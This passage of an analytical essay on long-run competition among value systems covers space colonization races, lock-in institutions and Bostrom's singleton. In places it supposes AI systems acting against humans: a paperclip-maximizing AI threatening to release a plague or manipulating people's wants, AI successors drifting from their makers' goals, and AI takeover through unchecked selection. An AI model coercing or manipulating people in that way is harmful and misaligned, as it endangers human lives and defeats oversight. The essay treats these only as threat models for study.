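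The last item on Christiano's list is that people care about things other than the long-run future. If humans devote only a tenth of their resources to influencing it, while the AIs devote all of theirs, the AIs might end up with 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that does not affect the rest of the argument.

Whether the humans' share of invested wealth falls only once depends on how they save. If they set aside nine tenths of their wealth for the present and reinvest everything the remaining tenth earns, the AIs' share jumps from 1 per cent to about 9 and stays there. If humans instead keep all their wealth invested but spend nine tenths of each year's income, their wealth grows at only 1 per cent a year when the AIs' grows at 10, and the AIs draw level after 51 years. The first plan saves a tenth of wealth and the second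 a tenth of income, but the humans' share stops shrinking only under the first, because nobody spends from the endowment.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied in the comments that even a one-time loss could waste much of the universe's potential. If people would have cared more about the future after thinking it over, the share they gave up because they hadn't yet thought about it is a real loss that they can't easily recover.

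### Patient fanatics

Patient people aren't necessarily good. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists have all worked hard to bring about their visions of the distant future. Christiano expected humanity's long-term values to be only modestly worse than his own, but Crawford thinks this overlooks such fanatics.

He illustrates the problem with the replicator equation. People who care about the future and roughly share Christiano's values start as 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 per time step. One group of fanatics starts at 0.2 per cent and spreads at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The first group's share rises to just over 20 per cent around step 8, then falls to about 1.2 per cent by step 20, when fanatics make up nearly all the rest of the population.

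Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever. In another example, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, and each drops to 0.8 when its turn is over. At every step, one of them is spreading faster than the well-meaning group, which spreads at a steady 1.5. But each fanatical group averages only 0.92, so the well-meaning group overtakes them all. In this model, a movement that grows explosively in a crisis and shrinks for the rest of the century isn't much of a threat unless it seizes power permanently during the crisis.

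These rates include recruitment, and Crawford's historical fanatics, such as the Nazis in the 1930s, gained much of their following by winning people over. With fixed goals, nobody switches sides. If the fanatics and the well-meaning group then both invest everything, they keep their starting ratio of 1 to 5, and they hold 17 and 83 per cent once the impatient majority has faded away. Patience greatly increases both groups' shares without favouring the fanatics over the well-meaning, so Crawford's objection depends on who the patient people are today.

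He also argues that people who take the future seriously may act less boldly than people who don't, because they are more aware of how much is at stake, how poorly they can predict the results of drastic action, and how wrong they might be about what is valuable. People with short-term aims can do things with very long-lasting consequences. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

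How much caution reduces a group's share depends on how often it causes a delay. If a group starts with half of everything and pauses once for ten years while others grow at 10 per cent a year, its share drops to 27 per cent and then holds steady. If it instead pauses for one year in every ten, it grows at an average of 9 per cent a year and its share falls to 1 per cent after 460 years. A group can therefore think hard once before a major decision and keep a substantial share, but not if it keeps hesitating.

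### Buhler's thesis

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) generalizes Bostrom's worry. Some values make their holders better at expanding, so the agents who end up with the most resources will tend to have those values. Buhler contrasts agents who value spreading for its own sake with agents who would hate to cause what he calls "space pollution".

Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilization, where agents with different values compete, from selection between civilizations. He expects selection within a civilization to matter far more, because it has more variety to select from, unless the civilization locks in its values early. To prevent this selection, lock-in has to fix each value system's share as well as its goals, perhaps through a binding compromise. Buhler's replies to commenters suggest that he has something like this in mind.

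Buhler calls the thesis trivially true but is very unsure how much it matters. It could matter a lot because advanced AI might speed up the competition. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson's idea that people today live in a "dream time", rich enough to believe and value almost anything without losing much by it. The postponement argument is a reason to think the thesis matters less. Buhler mentions Carl Shulman's claim that agents who want to create many happy lives would expand nearly as fast as agents who want only to expand, but finds it thought-provoking and far from unassailable.

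One commenter guessed that the effect is fairly weak within civilizations and extremely weak between them. The people now trying to control advanced AI seem grabbier than average, but not drastically, and strong selection would need many different agents competing for a long time. Buhler replied that the race he has in mind, to expand into space, hasn't begun. Both could be right, because selection that is weak today can become strong later.

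### Values that cannot wait

The thesis applies most strongly to values that an agent can't put aside while it grows. The clearest case is a refusal to expand. A group that thinks it wrong to take more than it has, and starts with half of everything, is down to about 1 per cent after 46 years if everyone else grows at 10 per cent a year. It still has everything it started with, and if its only concern is its own conduct, it has lost nothing it wanted. But a group that wants all wilderness left alone, including wilderness it doesn't own, has a reason to expand quickly, so that it can reach the wilderness first and guard it.

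Refusing to use certain means is more of a problem, because the refusal applies during growth and may slow it every year. Christiano acknowledges that agents with strong scruples about how they acquire resources could fall behind those with none, unless the majority agrees to suppress anyone unscrupulous. He doubts this will matter much in practice, but he isn't confident.

How much a value slows its holders' growth depends on how many other ways they have to grow. A commenter on Buhler's thesis compares advanced technology to a mountain summit. A group that refuses one path up can take another if there are many, but if the only path involves creating computer processes that suffer, a group that refuses to create them never reaches the top. In an intermediate case, where avoiding cruelty costs 5 per cent of a group's income, the group's share would fall from a half to 1 per cent by the time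 growth has reached $10^{40}$-fold.

Buhler thinks his thesis supports the conclusion that the most powerful civilizations won't care much about suffering. This is one of his more plausible applications, because an agent can postpone creating happiness but can't undo suffering it has already caused. Even so, the size of the effect depends on how many resources the cruel methods save, which nobody knows. If suffering turned out to be useless to well-designed machines, avoiding it would take almost no extra resources.

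Looking after people who are alive now can't wait either, since they will die without care. Christiano worries that this makes humans vulnerable. An AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, or could manipulate humans into wanting different things. Humans don't want to protect themselves by cutting off contact with one another.

The direct cost of keeping people alive is less of a worry, because it need not rise as the economy grows. Suppose it takes 1 per cent of a group's income at the start, and the group reinvests the rest. After a year, the same sum is only about 0.9 per cent of its income, and after fifty years it is less than a hundredth of a per cent. The group's holdings end up 1 per cent smaller than if it had looked after nobody. If it had instead spent 1 per cent of *every* year's income, it would have been left with an ever-smaller fraction of what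 it would otherwise have had. Selection therefore disadvantages a group much less for a duty to particular people than for a taste that grows with wealth, as long as the group still wants to grow once it has met the duty.

### The cost of checking successors

An agent that postpones its spending for centuries has to make sure that whoever spends the money still wants the same things. This is easy if it only has to copy a file. But a growing agent will also want cleverer successors with new designs, whose goals may take a lot of time and resources to check. An agent that cares little what its successors want can skip the checks, so competition may favour agents who check less.

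Suppose growth comes from better designs. Careless agents release a new design every 50 weeks, and careful agents take two weeks longer because they check it first. If careless agents grow at 10 per cent a year, careful agents grow at about 9.6 per cent. If careful agents start with half of everything, their share falls to 1 per cent after about 1,200 years, or to 3 per cent if growth stops after a $10^{40}$-fold increase.

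The careless group also loses some of its resources to successors with different values. If it loses more than about 0.4 per cent a year this way, its original values grow more slowly than the careful group's. Each careless value system could then shrink relative to the careful one even while the careless group as a whole outgrew it. Similarly, a lineage of the barcoded yeast could take over a flask while its cells changed. After a thousand years, the careless lineages might hold nearly all the resources but use them for goals that few of their founders would recognise.

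The agents who do best in such a contest want their successors to thrive whatever goals those successors end up with, so they don't see a changed goal as a loss. Similarly, a parent who hopes only that the children will be happy and successful has less to check than one who needs them to keep the family religion.

Checking might also take little work. An agent needs to check a design only once, however many exact copies it then makes, so the same check can take a much smaller share of resources for a group with a trillion machines than for a group with a thousand. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent gives trusted others the power to undo changes to its mind that it wouldn't have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint an earlier copy of itself to do this. But if cleverer designs are harder to check, the resources needed for checking could grow as fast as the economy.

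The pressure to skip checks should be strongest while agents can still claim new resources or find major new designs, because a few weeks' delay then sets an agent back the most. Once growth has ended and designs have stopped improving, exact copying is enough and there is little left to check. Careful agents therefore need to come out of the period of rapid change with a reasonable share of the world.

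If every agent in the starting mix insists on successors who share its goals, they all use resources to check for this, and none grows much faster than the others. A few agents that don't insist could outgrow the rest because they would spend fewer resources on checking. Unlike Bostrom's growth maximisers, they wouldn't have to care about growth more than the others did.

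## Expansion into space by civilizations with different goals

Nearly all the matter and energy that anyone could ever use is outside the solar system, and nobody owns it yet. If several groups with fixed goals set out to claim it, each group's final share will depend on how fast it spreads, how soon it starts, and whether it can keep what it reaches.

### Life at the leading edge

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who spread between scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, builds an economy there, and launches more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. All settlers have the same technology, which has stopped improving.

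Let $R(s)$ be a colony's resources after $s$ years, $C$ the cost of a seed, and $A(x)$ the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive a flight of distance $x$. On average, the colony then founds

$$G=\frac{R(s)}{C\,A(x)}$$

new colonies. If seeds fly at speed $v$, each generation advances by $x$ and takes $T=s+x/v$ years, so the group's average speed is $x/T$.

Suppose $G$ is above 1 for a group at the front, so its numbers there are growing. Some of its colonies could pull ahead by launching a little sooner or aiming a little farther, even though this lowers their $G$. Their descendants would become the new front. This stops only when the leaders move at the highest speed that still allows each colony to replace itself. At that speed, an average of one seed per colony succeeds, however many each colony launches.

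Slower groups fall behind the leading edge of expansion even if they have more colonies in total. If one group averages 50 per cent of the speed of light and another averages 49 per cent, the slower group is 100 light-years behind after 10,000 years, and the best places to settle are already taken when it arrives.

Colonists at the front have few resources to spare for anything except competing to expand. If one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk per light-year raises the chance of survival to one in a million, so a colony would use up to a million times as many resources per seed to get that protection. Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks behind.

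Hanson assumes enough "diversity or mutability" in the colonists' values, so either one is sufficient. Exact copying removes the mutability, but selection can still act on a diverse first wave. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter, lists stable personalities as a condition for this kind of selection, along with enough variety and enough generations. Fixed goals would fully meet the stability condition.

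The chapter also assumes that no central power controls the colonists. While the solar system is still growing quickly, its government can send better-funded and more advanced ships after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth and invention slow down, the government can't catch colonists with a long lead. Hanson estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

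### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, Carl Shulman replied to Hanson with a story about two neighbouring civilizations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could spread almost exactly as fast, because they could put off creating happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies.

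The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do later. But any such probe already needs star maps and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The extra instructions might add a billionth to that, and the data would be a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, a distance light covers in less than four days. An awkward gap between two stars could easily delay a probe by more than that.

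Exact copying helps the Eudaimonians here. A probe that lost its instructions for the end of the journey would do just as well in the race, so if copying introduced errors, those instructions would decay, much as cave fish lose their eyes.

Hanson largely agreed in the comments. He wrote that a group with much of the initial frontier could end up with much of the unburned resources if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else and used an oasis only once it was too far behind to affect the front. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

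Hanson's 2008 chapter had already suggested something similar. Long after the front has passed, a region belongs to whichever colonists the leading groups left behind. Hanson thinks selection at the front works only weakly against leaving anyone behind. If a colony's resources grow by 10 per cent a year and it sets aside 1 per cent for people who will stay, it makes up the loss in about five weeks. If it leaves them only what remains after it has sent out its last seeds, it loses no time. Everyone at the front could therefore behave like a Locust while the settled regions behind it held many different values.

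The case is harder for Shulman if the Locusts gain speed by destroying things that the Eudaimonians want to keep. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, imagines Locusts that burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would hate this as much as the Eudaimonians would, so those two could agree not to burn galaxies. The Locusts wouldn't agree, because they want to burn resources.

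Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn some resources too, as long as the extra speed gained them more than they burned. Locusts left behind the front would burn far more, for example by dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that could help the leaders go a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would stop well before that, and would have no reason to burn the last places they reached.

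### Why small differences in speed can matter so little

Growth in space can't stay exponential for long. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) points out that every new colony takes up room, so later ones have to travel farther. If colonies spread along a line, each can send out any number of new colonies, but on average only one will find a free place. On a surface, the number of colonies can grow no faster than the square of time, and in three dimensions no faster than the cube.

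Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, estimates that the reachable universe contains about $10^{22}$ stars, a number reached in only 73 doublings starting from one star. If the number of colonies doubled every century, they would need all those stars after 7,300 years, but even light would have travelled only 7,300 light-years by then.

A sphere that expands at speed $v$ for $t$ years has a volume of $\tfrac{4}{3}\pi v^3t^3$. Its growth rate is $3/t$, whatever its speed. After a thousand years it grows by 0.3 per cent a year, and after a million years by 0.0003 per cent. Two separate spheres that start at the same time therefore always have the same growth rate, and the ratio between their volumes stays at

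$$\frac{V_1}{V_2}=\left(\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)^3.$$

The volume a group can settle is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a group that is 1 per cent faster gets about 3 per cent more space, however long the expansion lasts. Hanson uses the same rule for a second, slower wave of colonists, which reaches about half the volume of the first if it travels at 79 per cent of the speed. In the replicator equation, shares change only while proportional growth rates differ. Those rates become nearly equal for distant civilizations, so selection between them practically stops, even though one of them will always be faster.

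### Why they can matter a great deal between neighbours

Two groups that start close together compete for the same stars. If they start $d$ light-years apart and one expands faster by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the slower group reaches stars first only out to about $d/\varepsilon$ light-years on the side facing away from the faster group. Beyond that distance, the faster group arrives first and blocks the slower group from expanding further.

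With a 1 per cent difference in speed and a starting distance of ten light-years, the slower group ends up in a bubble about a thousand light-years across. This assumes that probes can fly straight through territory that others have settled. If the faster group had to go around, the bubble would be much larger, but still tiny compared with the reachable universe.

With Shulman's difference of a trillionth, the bubble would close only after 10 trillion light-years. Neither group can travel that far, because the universe is expanding and even light can no longer reach galaxies that are now more than about 15 billion light-years away. Within that limit, the same simple geometry gives the following shares for two groups that start at the same time, ten light-years apart.

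| How much slower the second group is | Its share of reachable space |
|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 49.9% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 44% |
| 1 part in a billion | 3.4% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 0.003% |

The Eudaimonians do very well if Shulman's figure is right, and still fairly well if it is a hundred times too low. If it is ten thousand times too low, they lose nearly everything. This margin for error is less reassuring than it seems, because his figure of one trillionth is a rough guess about machines that nobody has designed.

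A lag in expansion speed becomes dangerous when, as a fraction, it reaches roughly the starting distance between two civilizations divided by the size of the reachable universe. For civilizations that start a billion light-years apart, this threshold is about 6 per cent, so neither needs to worry about small inefficiencies. Groups that leave the same solar system start with almost no distance between them, so their launch dates matter more. Over 10 billion light-years, a four-day head start makes up for a lag of one part in a trillion, but a lag of 1 per cent would require a head start of about 100 million years.

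### How much speed a burned galaxy buys

Sandberg calculates how fast a group could go if it could turn matter entirely into energy. Suppose it uses a fraction $f$ of its resources to build probes and the rest to launch them. Accelerating a mass $m$ takes energy $(\gamma-1)mc^2$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which moving clocks slow down. Setting this equal to the energy available gives $\gamma=1/f$, and the speed is

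$$v=c\sqrt{1-f^2}.$$

| Tonnes of matter used per tonne of probe | Speed, as a percentage of light speed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 87 |
| 10 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 99.995 |

Going from two tonnes to ten raises the speed by 15 per cent, but going from ten to a hundred raises it by only half a per cent. A probe that already flies at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light can't go 1 per cent faster, however much energy its owners use. They might still use the energy to shorten the stops along the way, which would also raise the average speed.

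Probes may reach a practical speed limit well before they run out of fuel. Near the speed of light, the thin gas between stars hits them like a beam of protons. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would heat up to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of the speed of light. A grain of dust could destroy a lightweight probe at lower speeds. If every group flies at the same limit, the Locusts gain nothing by burning more fuel.

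The limit isn't sharp, because heavier shields allow slightly higher speeds, and between close neighbours even a speed difference of one part in a billion could matter. But going faster takes few resources compared with those the probes can reach. Sandberg finds that even an extreme speed, with $\gamma$ at 100 million, requires the resources of a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed to reach 87 per cent of light speed. He concludes that a race for the universe need not waste much of it. One exception is a tie at the speed limit, where each side might launch enormous numbers of probes to improve its chance of winning.

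The expansion of the universe limits how far a slow probe can travel if it never accelerates again. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light can reach about 4 billion light-years. A sphere of that radius contains less than 2 per cent of the reachable volume, whereas the cube rule would give 12.5 per cent. Stopping every billion years to accelerate again extends the range to about 7.5 billion light-years, which brings the share close to what the cube rule gives. The Eudaimonians therefore need to refuel their probes along the way.

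### One long flight or many short ones

Hanson's seeds stop often, so small differences in speed can add up. If the time each stage takes varies randomly by about 10 per cent, and one lineage is on average 0.1 per cent slower than another, the slower lineage's lag becomes as large as the typical effect of random variation only after about 20,000 stages.

Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong have proposed a very different kind of expansion. As *Relativistic Colonization* describes it, a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe copies itself and sends more probes to every star there, so the process takes only a few generations. The post argues instead for a more efficient method that is closer to Hanson's.

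One group can beat another to its targets even if expansion takes only a few generations. Having few generations leaves little opportunity for new values to evolve, but exact copying has already ruled that out. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups launch from the same place at the same time, and the one with more resources sends a faster probe to every target the other has chosen. The poorer group gets nothing unless it can hide its plans or both have reached the speed limit. Direct launches thus favour the group that starts with the most resources, which may not be the one that cares most about expansion.

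The poorer group can also win if the richer one makes a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a star 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to fly straight there, but it can arrive in 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. To win, it must spend between seven and 40 years gathering resources, because after that the richer group is too far ahead. The richer group could have stayed in front by using the same plan.

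### Whether settled territory can change hands

If civilizations can defend what they settle, the race to settle space determines their final shares. If they can't, the Eudaimonians may never build anything, because every resource they divert from weapons puts them at risk. When a commenter raised this problem, Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large. He conceded that the need for defence could interfere with very slow plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years, but thought the Eudaimonians could at least use their resources quickly.

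Hanson assumes that invaders would lose far more than they gained. The 80,000 Hours video *war in space* (June 2026) considers the most extreme case, a war between two neighbouring galaxies whose inhabitants have invented everything useful. Its presenter, Rob Wiblin, draws on an analysis by Millidge and concludes that civilizations would probably keep the galaxies they were the first to colonize.

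The argument against attacking another galaxy depends mostly on distance. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy who fires a laser at the Milky Way is aiming at positions that will be 5 million years out of date when the beam arrives. Fast projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but a defender can make them miss by nudging them slightly off course. Invading ships have to brake, which makes them easy to see, and then fight an enemy who has had millions of years to build. An attacker who only wants resources would therefore do better to stay at home.

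An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, objects that the lasers would spread out far more than Millidge allows. Basic optics supports this, since infrared light from a mirror a thousand kilometres wide would cover a spot tens of millions of kilometres across by the time it reached the next galaxy. But a wider beam makes the attacker weaker, which strengthens the conclusion about distant wars.

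Between neighbouring stars, the same mirror could focus its beam on a spot less than a hundred kilometres wide, and its targets would have only a few years to move. Millidge expects defenders to have a much smaller advantage at that range. This is a problem for the Eudaimonians, because rivals from the same home planet would be close together early on, when defence is least reliable.

Carlsmith is not persuaded by people who tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defenders. A commenter on his talk put the probability that it does at about 80 per cent, and estimated that leaving Locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. That estimate assumes Locusts want to take territory rather than ruin it. Hanson notes that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with few resources but leave the attacker unable to use it. A group that enjoyed destruction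 for its own sake wouldn't mind losing the use of the oasis.

### Who is in the first wave

With exact copying, no Eudaimonian probe ever turns into a Locust, so Locusts can take part only if somebody launches them. Shulman thought launching Locusts was unlikely to attract much support, since the first launches would need a huge effort and the probes would do nothing but spread. Probes that promised their makers knowledge, protection or a good future would be easier to fund.

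This is a reason to expect few Locusts, but a few may be enough to matter. Hanson thinks that one or two colonists determined to win the race could dominate the front, given enough generations. Vallstrom suggests that we see no aliens because advanced societies gain less and less from extra resources, so they have no reason to fill a galaxy. That may be true of most of them, but here too a single exception could fill it.

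Recent writing on space settlement focuses more on who starts first. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Later trades or gifts might change who owns what, but ownership would still depend heavily on the initial distribution. On this view, a short period of unequal growth on Earth could have permanent effects.

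Like Davidson, *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources first. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks the first group to build a swarm of solar collectors around the sun would probably gain a decisive advantage, and that this could be only 10 to 35 years away. Another comment questions whether settling the solar system adds anything to the ordinary economic case for a first-mover advantage.

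A race to settle space could also lock in the wrong goals. One commenter on space settlement expects engineers to learn how to build the fastest possible probes before anyone has worked out what to do with the cosmos. Groups that feared losing would launch at once, and their probes would preserve values that the makers might have rejected after more thought. Shulman's probes could avoid some of this by obeying later orders from home. But because the universe is expanding, orders sent too late will never reach the most distant galaxies, so the probes there would have to keep the goals they left with.

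## Rules and agreements that could hold the mix in place

Faithful copying keeps new value systems from appearing, but the shares of existing ones can still change. Bostrom sees only two ways to stop fast growers from crowding out everyone else. Society can keep the fast growers out of the population or change the conditions that make them grow fast.

### Keeping some types out

Exclusion could work against mutants, but only up to a point, because people also change as they learn and grow up. Bostrom thinks preventing every such change might require a completely static society, with no experiments or reorganisation, which he considers undesirable in itself.

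If goals never change, that problem disappears. But some people already want to grow as fast as possible, and they would have to vanish from the population. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way for that to happen.

Excluding fast-growing types would hold the mix in place only if everyone left grew at the same rate. If the authorities removed a type that grew at 10 per cent a year, the next-fastest type, at perhaps 9.9 per cent, would take over instead. If they missed a few hundred members of a fast type, that type would still take over, but later.

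Exclusion is more promising for types that nobody has built yet, because banning a design doesn't require anyone to disappear. Bostrom suggests laws against powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values, as a supplement to other measures. But such a ban doesn't restrain people who would use obedient AIs to grow as fast as they can.

### Paying the slow growers

The other remedy is to change growth rates. Bostrom rejects the complaint that changing them would prop up the unfit, because laws and customs already influence which types do well. He points out that if a plague killed every mammal, its success wouldn't make the outcome good.

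A ban on mindless outsourcing would be crude, because outsourcing may be the best way to do many tasks. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it brings the largest returns. He would restrain only agents that reduce the room available to eudaemonic ones.

Take two groups that each own half of the world's resources and earn 10 per cent a year on them. The fast group reinvests everything. The slow group spends a tenth of its income on living well, so it grows at 9 per cent. Each year, a tax takes a fraction $\tau$ of the fast group's wealth and gives it to the slow group. If the fast group's share is $x$, the two growth rates are equal when

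$$0.10-\tau=0.09+\tau\,\frac{x}{1-x},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau=0.01\,(1-x).$$

When the two groups hold equal shares of the wealth, the tax takes half a per cent of the fast group's wealth each year, or 5 per cent of its income, and both groups grow at 9.5 per cent a year. Compared with having no tax, after 460 years the fast group has a tenth as much wealth, the slow group has ten times as much, and the whole economy is about a fifth of the size.

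| Slow group's share | Tax on the fast group's income | Growth rate of both groups | Fast group's holdings after 460 years, compared with no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.99% | 96% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.9% | 63% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 9.01% | 1% |

If growth stops after a $10^{40}$-fold increase, the only loss to the economy as a whole is that it reaches this limit about 40 years later. The slow group then has half of everything instead of about one part in ten thousand.

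The tax rate can stay constant as the groups' shares change. A tax of 0.5 per cent of wealth moves the fast group's share towards one half from any starting point, just as a steady loss of heirs capped it in an earlier example.

Bostrom wants eudaemonic agents to have as many resources as possible, which isn't the same as keeping their share constant. While growth continues, a lower tax can serve that aim better. With an annual tax of 0.1 per cent of wealth, the slow group's share falls to about 10 per cent after 900 years, but the group owns four times as much as it would under the higher tax. Once growth ends, the slow group owns more under the higher tax.

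A rule that closed *any* gap in growth would discourage saving. If the slow group spent its whole income, the fast group would have to hand over half of its income, and both would grow at 5 per cent. Fixing the tax rate in advance is safer. The tax office would also have to tell the groups apart, and fast growers would have an incentive to pose as music lovers.

### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

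Suppose one country adopts the 5 per cent income tax, while an equally rich neighbour has no tax and contains only fast growers. The shares inside the first country never change. But it grows at 9.5 per cent and its neighbour at 10, so its share of their combined wealth falls from a half to 1 per cent in about 920 years.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no rivals to outgrow it. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an alliance, or a self-enforcing moral code. It could interfere very little in daily life. Bostrom (2006) adds in *What is a singleton?* that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

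Space colonization is a problem for this plan because colonists at a spreading frontier can escape central control. Bostrom proposes delaying expansion until the singleton can give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. Perfect copying can't keep each value system's share fixed by itself, but it could produce enforcers who never abandon a rule that keeps the shares fixed.

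The argument assumes that protecting slow growers makes a country grow more slowly, and that its rivals can use their extra growth against it or claim resources it would have wanted. If all resources already have owners and borders are secure, a country can subsidise whatever it likes without losing share. So Bostrom's "only" is reasonable while the world is still growing, but too strong after growth has finished.

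### Promises that nobody can break

Bostrom also describes how slow growers might survive without a singleton at the outset. In a war over resources, he expects shifting alliances among many kinds of agents rather than a split into two camps. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an ally. Rival coalitions would then compete to recruit agents that were still unattached, and some eudaemonic agents would end up on the winning side, with allies who could never betray them.

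He regards the winning alliance as a kind of singleton, and the war as a costly and risky way to create it. Such a broad use of the term makes his claim hard to refute, because almost any arrangement that reliably restrains everyone would count as a singleton. Still, the example shows that nobody needs supreme power at the start if agents can make binding promises.

A promise not to attack an ally doesn't stop one member of an alliance from peacefully outgrowing another. The agreement would also need to cover growth, so Bostrom suggests separate tax codes for the two kinds of agent. Each group's terms would also depend on what it could offer during the war, so a value system with a thousandth of the world's resources might get very little.

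Countries might be able to make such promises without fighting first. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes treaties enforced by AI. Each side would check that all of the other side's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. To do so, inspectors would need to read an AI's goals from its neural weights, which nobody can yet do reliably.

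### What an institution needs in order to last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman work out how an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. The institution would have to keep those goals and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it.

Written rules are a poor way to preserve goals, because nobody can ask their authors about technology they never imagined. An institution could instead store a mind that understands the goals and start a fresh copy for each hard case. To limit drift, it could reset working copies often and have less experienced copies supervise them. It could also ask many fresh copies the same important question, giving each the evidence in a different order.

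If the copies still disagreed, the institution could pick an option that was safe but not ideal. A very cautious institution might halt philosophy, or even all technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think such methods would probably work, though they can't rule out every source of drift.

Preventing disruption is a separate problem, since an institution whose values never change can still lose a war. The assumption is that the institution starts with uncontested economic and military power. Backups around the world would protect it from local disasters, and nuclear power would keep its AIs running through the years of darkness after an asteroid impact. The institution would also have to stop opponents from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

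In the extreme case, a loyal AI would watch every person. Finnveden and colleagues quote a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, a rich institution could afford it. They suspect much less surveillance would be enough. Alien civilizations could still defeat the institution, however.

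Neither part holds the mix of values in place. An institution could last a million years and enforce only a ban on certain weapons, while value systems gained and lost share the whole time. Even "global value lock-in", as Finnveden and colleagues define it, only means that powerful actors' values come from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to leave it. An institution can hold the shares fixed only if its permanent goal includes a rule about growth or ownership.

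They also suggest that values might stabilise with little effort if people were immortal, technology were complete, anyone could cheaply give an AI any goal, and AIs were equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals. The last condition removes one source of unequal growth, but for growth to be equal, the agents would also have to be equally willing to save.

### How early divisions could last

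A government doesn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines rulers who are secure for ten years and use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

Whether the rulers can keep power forever depends on how fast their risk of losing it falls. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in each stage, they have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years, but they are certain to lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each stage, they have about an 81 per cent chance of keeping power forever.

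If star systems are easy to defend, resources could stay divided without any central ruler, and how they are handed out may matter more than any later policy. MacAskill compares several methods. Under "finders keepers", the most powerful groups at the time of settlement would keep their lead. An auction would favour the richest. A formula based on principle could avoid both problems, but a mistaken principle would have equally lasting effects.

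This is an exception to Bostrom's claim, because shares stop moving even though many independent powers remain. But they stop only after the stars have owners, so slow growers would still need protection during the race, or an agreement before it began on how to divide the stars.

### Who decides which AIs multiply

For AI, the people who allocate computing power may already have the control that a tax would require. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to animal breeding in *The Selfish Machine?*. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it reproduces on its own. Many dogs are meek because breeders didn't let aggressive ones reproduce, but other breeders deliberately produced fighting dogs.

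By this standard, they consider AI domesticated so far. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could select AIs for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich classify selection without new variation as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, and give most computer viruses as an example. It is marginal because it can't build new adaptations step by step, but it can still end in a takeover.

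Owners choose how fast each type of AI grows, so they could hold the mix steady by dividing computing power among the types in fixed proportions. But owners compete, and if a company whose AIs earn more can buy more computers, its AIs gain share along with the company. Selection then happens among the owners, as Bostrom would expect.

Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not favour selfish machines. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators demanded safety. This is a good reply to the fear that competition always rewards dangerous products, but it doesn't suggest that competition keeps each competitor's share constant. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy, so the demand for safety helped remove a competitor.

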